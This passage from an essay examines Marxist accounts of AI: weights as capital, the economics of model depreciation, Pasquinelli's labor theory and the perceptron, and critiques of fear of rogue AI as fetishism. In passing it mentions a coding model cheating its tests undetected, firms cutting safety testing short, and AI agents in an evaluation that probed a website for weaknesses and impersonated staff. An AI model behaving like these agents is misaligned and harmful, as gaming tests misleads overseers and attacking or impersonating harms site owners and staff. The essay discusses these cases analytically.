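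Timcke classifies a trained model as fixed capital because its owner can use it repeatedly. But for Marx a machine's value depends on the labor needed to reproduce it, and anyone who has the weights can copy them in minutes. By that measure the weights would lose nearly all their value as soon as training ended. The owner can still charge for their use because rivals don't have them and must train their own model. A Marxist could therefore count the labor of training an equivalent model, or treat the income as rent, like the extra profit of a mill whose owner controls the only waterfall. Timcke also says that serving more users takes little extra energy, but running a model is expensive, and he himself reports heavy computing bills.

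The training text is the hardest part to classify. A licensed newspaper archive is raw material with a price. But most of the text came from people the company never paid, such as those answering strangers' questions on forums. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, Lohmann (2026) lists grabs of unpaid work alongside grabs of energy, water and minerals.

The idea that the company exploits these writers as unpaid workers does not fit easily with Marx's theory. There, exploitation in a factory begins when an owner buys someone's capacity to work and directs it, and nobody at an AI company told the forum user what to write. One could instead treat the text like wind or scientific knowledge, which Marx said capital uses for free. A free input passes on no value, however useful it is, and a forum post was never for sale. This reading makes sense of the accounts, but it overlooks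 that the text, unlike wind, has an author who might lose her living.

The enclosure of common land is a better comparison for that injury, since companies have built private property out of something people shared. The comparison is still imperfect, because villagers lost the pasture at once, while a writer keeps her text and loses income only if the model competes with her. It is compatible with the comparison to wind, which concerns value rather than who had a right to the text.

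In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement made those books an expense retroactively but did not change any model's weights.

### How quickly a model loses its value

An AI model's weights are numbers that don't change with use, so they don't wear out as a spindle does. They can lose value only through what Marx called moral depreciation, when a cheaper or better model appears.

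Suppose a company spends $600 million to train a model, within the $500 million to $1 billion that Timcke reports for coming models. It expects to sell a billion answers a month for two years, or 24 billion answers. The company must then recover 2.5 cents of the training cost from each answer. If running the model costs another cent per answer, the company breaks even at a price of 3.5 cents. Dollars stand in for Marx's hours of labor.

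If the company has to retire the model after six months, it will have sold only 6 billion answers and would have to recover 10 cents of the model's cost from each. Buyers will not pay a higher price just because the company misjudged how long the model would last. At the old price, the company recovers $150 million and loses the other $450 million.

The price is unlikely to stay at 3.5 cents for even six months. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This covers the cost of getting the answers but not of training the model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare the decline to a new car's price falling from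 $50,000 to $296 in two years.

If competition lowers the price of our company's answers at that rate, the price in cents after *t* months is

3.5 × 13^(−*t*/12).

After about 5.9 months, the price of an answer falls to one cent, which is what it costs to run the model. From then on the company would lose money on every answer, so it switches the model off. By then it has recovered about $58 million of its $600 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 5-fold rate, the company runs the model for a little over nine months and recovers about $93 million.

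Real companies do better than this because they don't sell answers of the same quality for long. They charge more for abilities that no rival offers yet, as Marx's mill owner did when he was first to install a new machine, and they use what they learned from training one model to train the next. They also devalue their own products. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test in January 2025, and that the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for 0.04 cents in mid-2026. The price fell about 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold over eighteen months at Epoch's average rate.

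The example helps explain why a company might release a model before understanding it. If our company spends the first month after training on further safety tests, it gives up about $21 million of the $58 million it could have recovered. The threat of a cheaper machine, which drove Marx's mill owners to lengthen the working day, also gives a model's owner a reason to cut testing short. The sums involved are large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

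### From capital's autonomy to capital as an agent

Some writers go further and treat capital itself as the artificial intelligence. The best known is the British philosopher Nick Land. Steinhoff draws on Land's work of the 1990s but disowns his later far-right writing. In Steinhoff's summary, Land saw capital as software that has so far run on human hardware. On this view, the market was an early form of capital's intelligence, computers are giving it better hardware, and it will need people only while it is underdeveloped. In 2014 Land wrote of a "teleological identity" of capitalism and AI, meaning that they tend toward the same end.

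Primož Krašovec reached a similar view in 2018. He argued that capital's autonomy is real, not a fetishistic illusion, because competition forces every firm to upgrade its technology regardless of what anyone wants. He imagined an app that gives yoga advice and earns a profit almost unaided, and concluded that the company exploits the app. Steinhoff rejects that conclusion because the app is fixed capital and doesn't sell labor power of its own.

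Krašovec is right that competition constrains owners, but "autonomy" here covers several different things. A factory that needs no workers can still have an owner who decides what it makes. Weavers can be ruined by a market that nobody controls and that decides nothing itself. Neither case shows that capital is an agent, which would require showing that it pursues something.

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, try to make this precise with the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In their model, an agent is a rule that takes the history of past observations and actions and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Capital comes in small units, like cents, and each unit allows whoever directs it to observe and do certain things. The reward *r* for an action is the amount of new capital it generates, so accumulated capital at time *t* is the sum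 of all rewards so far:

*G*ₜ = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ.

Carissimo and Korecki argue that the agents of capital may be citizens, companies or nations, and that an agent that directs more capital has more agency, as a fund manager with $100 million can do more than a clerk with $100. They count language models as part of capital. They also see something like a will in capital as a whole, because most people want peace and a healthy environment, yet capital keeps growing through war and the destruction of nature.

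They concede that capital also grows in peacetime and through investments that improve nature. A more serious problem is that one of their propositions simply states that a capital agent's goal is to increase itself. Their mathematics shows how to describe capital as an agent once we assume this goal. A river could also be described as an agent this way, with a reward for every meter it descends.

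The mill owners who answered the ten-hour law by speeding up their machines are better evidence that capital as a whole pursues a goal, although people did all the searching. But a language model need not share that goal, just as a cashier who steals from the till doesn't share the company's goal of making a profit. Competition does tend to weed out models that don't make money, so Land's defenders could reply that the models that survive in the long run will serve accumulation. But buyers and owners can select only for what they notice. A coding model that cheats on its tests undetected will sell as well as an honest one, and perhaps better if its scores are higher.

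One useful feature of Carissimo and Korecki's model is that it defines the agent as whatever determines what the capital does, which may not be its owner. If a pension fund lets an AI program trade its savings, the pensioners still own the money, but the program is the agent.

### Owning a model and controlling it

The owner of a machine has the right to use it, sell it, keep others from using it and take the profit. Controlling a machine means being able to make it do what one wants and stop it from doing anything else. Fixed capital concerns ownership and use. In Marx's example, an ox is fixed capital when it pulls a plough but not when someone eats it.

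Whether a file of model weights is fixed capital depends on how it is used. It is fixed capital when a company uses it to sell answers, a commodity when the company sells a copy, and neither when a student runs it at home out of curiosity. If the model tends to cheat on coding tests, it will tend to do so in all three settings. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) observes that theories that explain automation by value usually take no position on a machine's design. Such theories can still address who profits, but predicting what the machine will do requires considering its design.

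Ownership still matters to control, because it gives a company the right, and usually the means, to retrain a model or switch it off. To use that control, the owner has to be able to tell what the model is doing and be willing to lose income while he finds out. A defender of the instrument view could say that ownership is control enough, since an owner will not keep paying for a machine that works against him, but this is true only of faults he can see.

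Steinhoff doubts that owners will understand what their machines are doing. He borrows the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's idea of intellectual debt, which a company builds up when it relies on answers it cannot explain. Steinhoff imagines an economy of companies that no longer know how or why they do what they do, only whether their capital is growing. He hopes that opponents of capitalism could exploit this ignorance, for instance by feeding misleading data to the machines. But a model could also go wrong without sabotage, and its owners would be just as ignorant. Starting from Marxist premises, Steinhoff thus arrives at a situation where companies own machines they do not control.

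Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, AI agents in an outside group's alignment evaluation probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Knowing who owned the agents would help in deciding who should answer for this. An investigator would have to read the agents' instructions to find out whether anyone had wanted them to attack the site, then change those instructions and run the agents again to find out what they were pursuing.

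## Pasquinelli's labor theory of AI, 2023–2026

Marxists who classify AI as fixed capital usually say little about how engineers design it. Matteo Pasquinelli, the philosopher who traced Marx's idea of the general intellect to William Thompson, focuses on its design. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he argues that the "inner code" of AI comes from "the intelligence of labour and social relations", not from engineers imitating the brain. The book won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an annual award for Marxist writing, in 2024.

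The title refers to the workshop owner, who watched his workers, divided the work among them and compared their output. Pasquinelli thinks engineers have been building this supervision into machines ever since. He opens with truck drivers, whom few people in the twentieth century would have called intellectual workers. Engineers who tried to automate driving found that it takes split-second decisions, habits that drivers cannot fully explain, and unwritten rules that differ from place to place. He concludes that "all labour is logic", and that AI captures a logic already present in people's work.

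### Babbage's engine and the French clerks

Charles Babbage's Difference Engine is the best case for this theory, because Babbage said where he got the idea. He wanted to mechanize the French project in which clerks who could only add and subtract produced mathematical tables. The clerks could do this because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always increase by 2. To find the next square, a clerk adds 2 to 7 and gets 9, then adds 9 to 16 and gets 25. The clerk never has to multiply, so a machine that only adds can do the same work.

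Babbage could see from the division of labor which operations to mechanize, but not how to mechanize them. Tarnoff (2025) explains in *The Labor Theory of AI* that Babbage represented decimal digits with gears and struggled to make a column that passed nine carry a one to the next column. A clerk does this without thinking, so the French office had no solution for Babbage to copy. The British government withdrew its funding in 1842, when he had built only a small prototype.

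Tarnoff also doubts that the wish to control workers explains the working computers of the 1940s. Governments paid for them to break codes, aim artillery and design the hydrogen bomb, and companies adapted them later. Pasquinelli's book contains a partial answer, since he points out that the state was automating its paperwork long before the war, for example with the punched-card machine that counted the 1890 US census. This supports the broad claim that computers took over clerks' work, but it doesn't show that they were built to help factory owners supervise workers.

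### How a perceptron works

Pasquinelli's other main case is the perceptron, the first artificial neural network and an ancestor of today's language models. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented it in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with funding from the US Navy, which hoped it would learn to pick out enemy ships in images. Monthly Review calls this episode the high point of the book.

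A perceptron with two pixels is enough to show the method. Each pixel is either bright (1) or dark (0). Suppose we want the machine to detect an edge, and to answer yes only when the left pixel is bright and the right one dark. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The machine outputs yes if *s* is greater than zero and no otherwise. Both weights start at zero. When the machine wrongly outputs no, it adds each pixel's value to that pixel's weight. When it wrongly outputs yes, it subtracts the value.

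| Image (left, right) | Correct answer | Score | Machine's answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Yes | 0 | No | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | No | 0 | No | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 1 | Yes | 0, −1 |
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | No | 0, −1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 0 | No | 1, −1 |

After these five steps, the machine answers correctly for all four images. It now subtracts the right pixel from the left, a rule nobody gave it.

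We can also picture this on graph paper, with the two pixel values as coordinates. Each image is then a point, and the machine has found a straight line with the yes on one side and the noes on the other. An image with 400 pixels is a point in a 400-dimensional space, which nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

The method has a limit, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in *Perceptrons* (1969). TripleAmpersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes the controversy that followed. Suppose the machine should answer yes when exactly one of the two pixels is bright. Each weight must then be positive, so two bright pixels also give a positive score, and the machine wrongly answers yes. No amount of training helps, because no straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases. Networks with more layers can solve the problem.

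### Whether the perceptron copies labor

On Pasquinelli's account, Rosenblatt's perceptron automated a tool for sorting people into grades. His evidence is that the perceptron treats pixels as coordinates, an idea he traces to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, in which Rosenblatt had trained. A psychologist can treat a pupil's marks on ten tests as ten coordinates, and Charles Spearman used a similar technique to estimate "general intelligence". Others used the results to rank workers. Lewis Terman wrote in 1919 that people with an IQ of 75 or below ordinarily belonged in unskilled labor.

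This ancestry is not what the theory predicts. Babbage's engine took over steps that separate clerks had performed, but nobody had divided the work of recognizing a ship among people who each checked one pixel. The mathematics is also too general to be strong evidence of its origins, since a geologist could use it to sort rocks by mineral content.

Rosenblatt's description of perceptrons only partly supports Pasquinelli. Glass Bead's *machines that morph logic* quotes Rosenblatt as saying that they were not meant as "detailed copies of any actual nervous system" and were more likely "extreme simplifications" of one. That is good evidence against the claim that a neural network reproduces a brain. But a simplified model of a brain is still a model of one, so Rosenblatt could have borrowed from both neurophysiology and psychometrics.

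In *Unlearning Machines* (New Left Review, 2024), Rob Lucas calls Pasquinelli's book probably the most sophisticated attempt so far at a critical theory of AI, but also "barely a history". He finds little social history in it, and thinks it connects Babbage to the division of labor much better than it connects the perceptron. He grants that Pasquinelli may still be right at the most abstract level, because machines have been absorbing the thinking in people's work for two centuries.

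Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, makes a similar complaint. He notes that Pasquinelli concedes that AI takes its form from neural networks, and that Pasquinelli adds only that these networks are the best at mirroring social cooperation. Kohlbry argues that this does not explain concretely how relations between owners and workers drove the technology.

Pasquinelli replied within weeks in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*. He says he never set out to write a social history based on workers' testimony, and calls the book a socio-technical history of how labor and technology shape knowledge. This reply answers the complaint about missing voices but not the one about missing causes.

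In the same reply, Pasquinelli criticizes Franz Borkenau, who argued in the 1930s that the division of labor directly produced the mechanical worldview of early modern science, and Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who matched the abstractions of Greek philosophy to the first coins. Pasquinelli says such analogies are common when a scholar is forming a hypothesis but should not usually serve as the thesis. By that standard, the likeness his own theory draws between a neural network and social cooperation is a reason to look for a cause, which he still has to find.

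### Four kinds of theory

Pasquinelli qualified the book in "Vectors for Workers", the lecture he gave in London in November 2025 as winner of the Deutscher prize. He sorts theories of automation into four kinds, which the self-acting mule can illustrate. A standpoint theory explains the mule by conflict, since owners wanted to break the spinners' power. A labor theory explains its design by the movements of the spinners it replaced. According to a metric theory, methods of measuring work suggest new machines, so a historian would ask how owners had timed and counted the spinners' output. According to a value theory, owners bought the mule because it raised their profits.

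Pasquinelli says that the book "focused mostly on the labour theory" and that he now wants to combine all four. This change is sensible because a historian no longer has to find a division of labor behind every part of a design, and because psychometrics, which fitted the labor theory badly, fits the metric theory well.

Elsewhere in the lecture, he broadens the labor theory. He writes that the constitution of AI "is the global division of labour", and finds a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between labor, automation and the commodity. He had warned against this kind of reasoning the year before. He reaches it by defining all knowledge as a division of labor in a broad sense, because knowledge arranges things in relation to one another. By that definition, a star chart would also be a division of labor, and no discovery about AI could count against the theory.

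He also proposes measuring how much living labor has become dead labor in a model by the ratio of the model's weights to the dimension of its training data. If "dimension" means size, the ratio doesn't measure that amount, because a company that doubles both the weights and the text gets the same ratio even though it has used twice as much of other people's writing.

### Autonomous AI as fantasy

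On his web page for the book, Pasquinelli calls the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy", because algorithms have always imitated the organization of labor and their purpose "remains blind automation". In the book's introduction, he adds that writers on superintelligence, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, never explain in enough technical detail which algorithms would produce it. He also argues that, since the industrial age, stories about autonomous machines have hidden the workers behind the machines.

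The point about hidden workers is strongest when the workers are still doing the job. Eighteenth-century audiences admired the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that could play only because a man was hidden inside. Amazon later named its platform for small online tasks after it. The people who label data for a language model also deserve to be seen and paid, but once the model has been trained, it can answer without them.

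The complaint about technical detail was reasonable when nobody knew which methods would lead to capable AI. It does not apply to Christiano, who explains how a specific method, reinforcement learning, could go wrong.

In his lecture Pasquinelli added an argument like Ivashchuk's. He inferred from the decline of models trained on other models' output that AI always needs fresh human material and is "never autonomous". He thought language models were already struggling to give consistent answers for this reason. The mathematical proofs of the following year make that diagnosis hard to defend. Even if the dependence is permanent, it would not show that a model does what people want, because something can depend on people and still act against their wishes.

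The word "autonomous" can mean conscious, able to do without people, or pursuing goals that nobody chose. Pasquinelli's web page puts it next to "sentient" and mentions LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed was conscious. Even if LaMDA felt nothing and AI will always need people, that doesn't settle whether AI could pursue goals that nobody chose.

A sympathetic reader raises a further difficulty for the claim that algorithms imitate social life. In *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*, Levant asks whether human intelligence might also come from absorbing social practices, as Ilyenkov and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky believed. If it does, a social origin cannot distinguish machines from people.

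In *30-Second Book Review No.3*, Hall accuses Pasquinelli of deciding the politics of AI in advance. His review is a mock prompt that instructs a chatbot to settle the question by starting from a nineteenth-century theory of automation. The joke is unfair in one respect, because Pasquinelli thinks people could design quite different machines under different social relations, and he looks to the cooperative movement for a model. But he does rule out in advance that a machine might cause trouble whoever owns it. He also believes AI has replaced managers before workers, as when an app instead of a foreman assigns jobs to a delivery rider. That makes ruling out such trouble more serious, because a faulty program that manages people has power over them that a faulty loom never had.

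### What a learned ability changes

Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, says that left-wing books on AI such as Pasquinelli's "often fail to grasp basic facts about the technology". He says this in passing, in a review of a different book, and gives no example. The criticism is hard to sustain against Pasquinelli, whose account of the perceptron's mathematics is sound. Villarreal's more general complaint, that left-wing theory shows little curiosity about how AI might differ from earlier machines, is better.

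Pasquinelli does discuss one such difference, and it weakens his dismissal of autonomous AI. In the book's last chapter, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) contrasts a loom, whose parts can move in only a few ways, with a machine-learning model, which adjusts itself to its data by trial and error. The same model can learn to steer a car or to translate. He calls this the "automation of automation", because training takes over the job of the engineer who once studied a task and designed a mechanism for it.

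If so, we can no longer tell from the machine's design what it will do. Suppose someone trains the two-pixel perceptron to detect the opposite edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. Its weights become −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1, and it gives the opposite output whenever exactly one pixel is bright. The wiring, the learning rule and the history of psychometrics behind them are the same in both cases.

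Pasquinelli could answer that labor now shapes the machine through the examples it is trained on. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk helped to label ImageNet, the image collection used in a celebrated contest that a neural network won in 2012. This is the best version of his theory, and it explains much of what models can do. Models can translate well, for example, largely because people had already translated a great deal of text.

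But supplying the examples is not the same as deciding what the machine learns from them. Suppose the operator wants an edge detector but forgets to include the image with two bright pixels. The perceptron makes one correction, reaches weights of 1 and 0, and then classifies all three training images correctly. When shown two bright pixels, however, it reports an edge, because it has learned to respond only to the left one. The operator's purpose and the labels on the other three images were the same as before, so to predict the mistake, one would have to know which image was missing.

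This perceptron only sorts images, so the example shows an unintended ability rather than an unintended goal. A language model trained to act as an agent has billions of weights and learns ways of acting as well as sorting. Its developers cannot list every situation in which it will be used, and they cannot work out its rule from two numbers. Tarnoff writes that nobody really knows how such models work, although everyone knows how developers train them. Pasquinelli's history can show whose work a company wanted to automate and whose examples it used. To find out what the model learned from those examples, researchers have to test it in situations that its training left out.

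## Is fear of rogue AI a form of commodity fetishism? The argument of 2021–2026

Several critics on the left have tried to explain why many people take the idea of autonomous AI seriously, though Pasquinelli dismissed it as a fantasy. They argue that the power people fear is real but belongs to capital, and that people attribute it to machines much as Marx thought they attribute value to commodities. They conclude that the fear of rogue AI is a case of commodity fetishism.

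### Enchanted determinism

*Atlas of AI* (2021), by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of Southern California, provided a basis for this argument. It traces AI back to the lithium mines, warehouses and data centers that it depends on. In the conclusion, Crawford discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. DeepMind's published diagram of how the program learned showed no machines, workers or investment. Crawford contrasts it with the blueprint of a Google data center in Oregon. The center relied on public sewers, gas mains and cheap electricity, and Google's lobbyists had negotiated with local officials for six months to get tax exemptions and guaranteed energy.

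Crawford and the historian Alex Campolo call the attitude behind such diagrams "enchanted determinism". AI systems seem enchanted because nobody can fully explain how they get their results, and deterministic because people trust them to predict everyday life. *Enchanted Determinism* connects this attitude to claims of "superhuman" accuracy for methods that no theory yet explains. Crawford thinks the attitude makes AI look too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse.

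She calls AI utopians and dystopians "metaphysical twins". Utopians expect AI to solve every problem, while dystopians fear that a superintelligence will dominate or destroy humanity. She argues that both locate power in technology alone and ignore the people who own and use it. She adds that dystopians rarely consider how many people are already dominated with the help of computer systems.

Her own account of Go programs raises a difficulty, because it takes the magic out of their surprising moves but still gives them a goal. She says the programs simply play millions of games, analyze the results "to optimize for winning outcomes" and play millions more. A review in New Politics, *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, restates her view as the claim that AI mimics rather than thinks. That claim fits AlphaGo Zero badly, since the program learned without any human games to mimic.

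The best-known statement of the argument comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who told an interviewer that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He meant the fear that capitalism will use technology against us. An example is a clerk who expects to lose her job to a program that works exactly as her employer hopes. The fear that the program will do something her employer never wanted is different, and Chiang allows for it by saying "most".

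### A will that belongs to nobody

In *Why We Fear AI*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer (2025), who have worked in cognitive science, linguistics and machine learning, build a theory around Chiang's remark. They first consider whether the alarm is just marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a venture capital conference in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". They accept that such talk helps to sell AI, but point out that this does not explain why it resonates with people who have nothing to sell.

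Their explanation begins with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to fetch water and cannot stop them when the house floods. They compare the brooms to the oil industry. An oil well can extract oil because it is an oil well, but it must extract it because it is capital. A board of directors decides how much to pump, yet a chief executive whose company earned less than investors expected would soon lose his job, and the company would fall behind its rivals. The will to profit is therefore "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's".

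Blix and Glimmer then argue that people cannot really imagine a will that belongs to no one. They take this from the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who wrote that global capitalism has no center and that this fact is "radically unthinkable". People may know that nobody is in charge and still feel that somebody must be.

They find a parallel in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. People interpret language by guessing what the speaker intends. If a dinner guest asks whether you can pass the salt, you understand that she wants it. People also guess at the intention behind a chatbot's answers, even if they believe the text has no author.

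A talking machine seems to supply both the missing author of the text and the missing owner of the will to profit. People imagine a mind behind the text, and because the only autonomous machines they have known are run as capital, they imagine that this mind has the will to profit. Blix and Glimmer present this conclusion as a "suspicion" and add that class affects how people experience the story. An executive may experience the will to profit as his own, while a researcher who might lose her job for discussing the risks of AI experiences it as a threat.

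Blix and Glimmer's example is the well-known story of an AI whose only aim is to make paper clips. Its makers did not foresee where that aim would lead, and it turns the whole Earth into paper clips. Blix and Glimmer read this as the sorcerer's apprentice set in a factory. They think the story is about the effects of using tools to pursue profit without limit, and that people who tell it wrongly blame superintelligence.

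The account of the oil company is convincing. It applies Marx's idea of capital as an automatic subject to a modern boardroom and explains how people can keep doing something none of them would choose. The account of the chatbot is also sound, because people easily read intentions into text. But neither account shows that the paperclip story is about profit.

The machine in the story has a different goal from a company. A firm that made paper clips for profit would stop when the price fell below the cost, and its owners would invest in something else. The machine would keep making paper clips even if no customers were left. In Marx's terms, it pursues a useful thing, like a peasant who sells corn to buy clothes, but the story makes that pursuit as limitless as capital's pursuit of profit. The story would also work without a company, since a public stationery office that gave a machine the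 same instruction would get the same result.

The fear is also older than talking machines, so a theory about chatbots can at most explain why it spread. Blix and Glimmer observe that the ship's computer in *Star Trek* understands speech and frightens nobody, and they take this as evidence that language alone does not cause the fear. A safety researcher would agree but add that the computer waits for commands and pursues no goals between them.

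### Phantom subjects and hidden workers

Alex Levant had earlier argued that the agency of objects is human activity in the form of a thing. *The AI Fetish* (Levant, 2025) applies this idea to AI and repeats a sentence he first published in 2018: "Today's machines are animated not by technology, but by capital". He says that AI systems have a "phantom subjectivity", meaning that they seem to have intentions of their own, and that they seem this way because they are commodities, not because they are good at imitating human thought. He concludes that machines already rule over people, as many expect them to in the future.

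His evidence concerns the work that AI companies keep out of sight. OpenAI relied on workers in Kenya, some earning as little as $1.32 an hour, to review traumatizing material for ChatGPT's safety systems. Richard Kirk of the University of California, Los Angeles, uses similar evidence in *The Fetish of Autonomy* to argue more bluntly that a model appears intelligent only because thousands of people have already judged and shaped its answers.

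Like Pasquinelli's history, this evidence shows whose work went into a model but not what the model will do. Kirk also imagines a future AI that can perform even this hidden work. If that happened, hidden human labor could no longer explain why the system looked autonomous.

Levant knows the technology better than many critics. He adopts the "AI realism" of Holly Lewis's *Toward AI Realism* (Spectre, 2024), which asks critics to understand how models work as well as the social relations around them. He reports that step-by-step problem-solving, planning and the use of several tools have appeared in large models although nobody programmed them in, and he calls such abilities "theoretically unexplained yet empirically undeniable". This is hard to reconcile with his statement, a few pages earlier, that AI systems cannot go beyond their "programmed parameters". If planning can appear without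 being programmed, Levant needs to explain why an aim could not appear the same way.

He also compares people today to the audience that supposedly fled from a film of an arriving train in 1896, though he adds that historians have found no evidence of such a panic. The comparison assumes what he has to prove, because an AI agent, unlike a filmed train, can do real damage, such as deleting a database.

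John Bellamy Foster, the editor of Monthly Review, updated the charge in an essay for the magazine, *The Fetishism of AI* (2026). He builds on Crawford and focuses mainly on money. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $150 billion on capital investment in 2022 and planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Foster argues that fetishism makes this expansion "seem unstoppable" because people see AI as pure computation and take for granted that the market will decide how companies use it.

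Foster's version of the argument is easier to reconcile with the safety researchers' concerns than Crawford's is. He counts the demand to pause AI development until people understand the dangers among the notable struggles over AI. Like Pasquinelli, he expects AI systems to decline as they train on their own output, but he attributes this both to capital and to "their own inner technological logic". His prediction implies that a system's design can cause trouble its owners did not want.

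### Replies from the left

Some of the sharpest objections come from other Marxists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, Villarreal (2023) argued against both utopian and dystopian prophecies. But in his 2025 review of *Why We Fear AI*, he complains that Blix and Glimmer never take the safety researchers' case seriously. He thinks the book explains these researchers' fear without answering the many essays and videos in which they say why they expect AI to escape control.

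He also doubts the explanation. In their later chapters, Blix and Glimmer argue that professionals fear AI because automation could lower their rank and discredit the belief that they owe it to their intelligence. They discuss Amazon's warehouses, where software that checks how workers stow goods came before a robot that could stow them. Checking is easier to automate but ranks higher in the company. They say this is why the surveillance software, rather than the robot, reminds people of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

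Villarreal replies that there is plenty of fear of robots in the comments under videos of Boston Dynamics' walking robots. He thinks people fear general abilities that an agent could use for any purpose. He adds that the people who first worked out the case for runaway AI, nearly twenty years earlier, were mostly isolated teenagers on internet forums, not professionals with a position to defend. Video comments are weak evidence, but the history is a real problem for a theory that explains the fear by the anxieties of managers.

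In Boston Review (2024), Evgeny Morozov directs the accusation at the critics. He says "realists" accept today's AI as more or less the only feasible kind, while "refuseniks" denounce it as a product of the military or of the industry's fantasies. Both treat AI as fixed when it could have been different. He asks what computer scientists might have built if the Cold War had not influenced them. Crawford comes close to the position he criticizes when she compares democratizing AI to democratizing weapons manufacturing. Levant disagrees with her and wants AI under public ownership.

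Another objection is that capital is only part of the cause. Arena's *From Cyber-Meadow to Gaming Brains* attributes the rush to expand AI partly to an older cultural wish to transcend the human condition, and holds that AI has a "species-ending capacity". On this view, abolishing the profit motive alone would not remove the danger.

The Marxist literary scholar Darko Suvin shows how hard it can be to keep the two fears apart. In *I Am Afraid of AI* (2024), he expects AI to help kill or injure millions of people, above all in war, and calls the idea of a superior machine intelligence that will save or damn us "silly". Yet he approvingly cites a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and become more dangerous as a result. Wiener also feared that operators would lose track of a machine's "real tactical intentions".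 Suvin wants every AI system to have some equivalent of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Without one, he argues, a system is indifferent to any destruction it causes, which is much how safety researchers describe their problem.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Suppose a mine's owner has cheated a coal miner for years, and the miner's resentment leads him to believe that the roof of his tunnel is about to fall. An inspector would still have to check the props, since the roof might in fact be unsafe, perhaps because the owner saved money on timber.

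Blix and Glimmer's explanations for the fear of AI are among many. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* cites the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's suggestion that people fear robots because they can only imagine machines as slaves. Each explanation may be true of some people, but none helps predict what an AI agent will do when it meets an obstacle.

Explaining why people hold a belief can still weaken the case for it. If people would tell stories about killer machines whether or not such machines were possible, the popularity of the stories is no evidence that they are possible. Blix and Glimmer collect headlines from *The Times*, Fox News and CNN about AI that might enslave or exterminate us, and anyone who believed in the danger because of such headlines should be less confident. Christiano's argument about reinforcement learning does not rely on them, so a critic who wants to answer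 it has to discuss what training does to a model.

The same kind of explanation can be used against the opposite belief, that AI agents are obedient tools. A company that sells AI agents wants its customers to believe this, and a writer steeped in *Capital* will expect to find an owner's purpose behind any machine. Neither fact shows that AI agents are disobedient.

Blix and Glimmer say early on that their subject is why people react to AI as they do, and they could explain that without settling whether the reaction is justified. But they also call the link between profit and superintelligence in the paperclip story a "false identification". To show that it is false, they would need an argument about machines, and in their first chapter they argue only about people and capital.

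### What a system would keep if nobody sold it

A stronger form of the fetishism charge does not depend on anyone's psychology. For Marx, fetishism means mistaking a social power for a property of a thing. Kirk quotes Marx's statement that the commodity form has "absolutely no connection with the physical nature of the commodity". If the apparent goals of AI are like value in this respect, people who fear them are mistaken about what kind of thing a goal is.

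If a university trained a Go program and let students play against it for free, without ever selling it, the program would have no price and earn no profit. It would still play to win. Its pursuit of victory therefore differs from value, which it would have only if people produced it for exchange.

The oil well gives the opposite result, because nothing about its pipes and pumps would require it to keep running if nobody needed to profit from it. Blix and Glimmer are therefore right that its apparent will is social. But they are wrong to extend this to every machine that seems autonomous, because a Go program, unlike a well, has a means of choosing between actions. They also allow that AI is "a tool with properties of its own", and pursuing a goal could be one of those properties without contradicting their theory.

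Kirk makes a similar slip when he says that attributing "value or generative capacity" to AI mistakes dead labor for autonomous intelligence. Treating value as a natural property of a machine is fetishism as Marx defined it. But a model has generative capacity, the ability to produce text or images, even if no one pays for the results.

Levant's sentence about what animates machines conflates the question of why a data center is running at all with the question of which of several possible commands an agent sends next. Capital explains the first, because a company pays for the electricity in the hope of profit, but not the second.

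A defender of the charge could reply that companies choose training rewards to make money, so any goal that comes out of training has a social origin. That is true, but a social cause can produce a property that no longer depends on society. A chemical firm may develop a pesticide for profit and rush its release to beat a rival, but the pesticide would still poison a bird on an island where nobody buys or sells anything.

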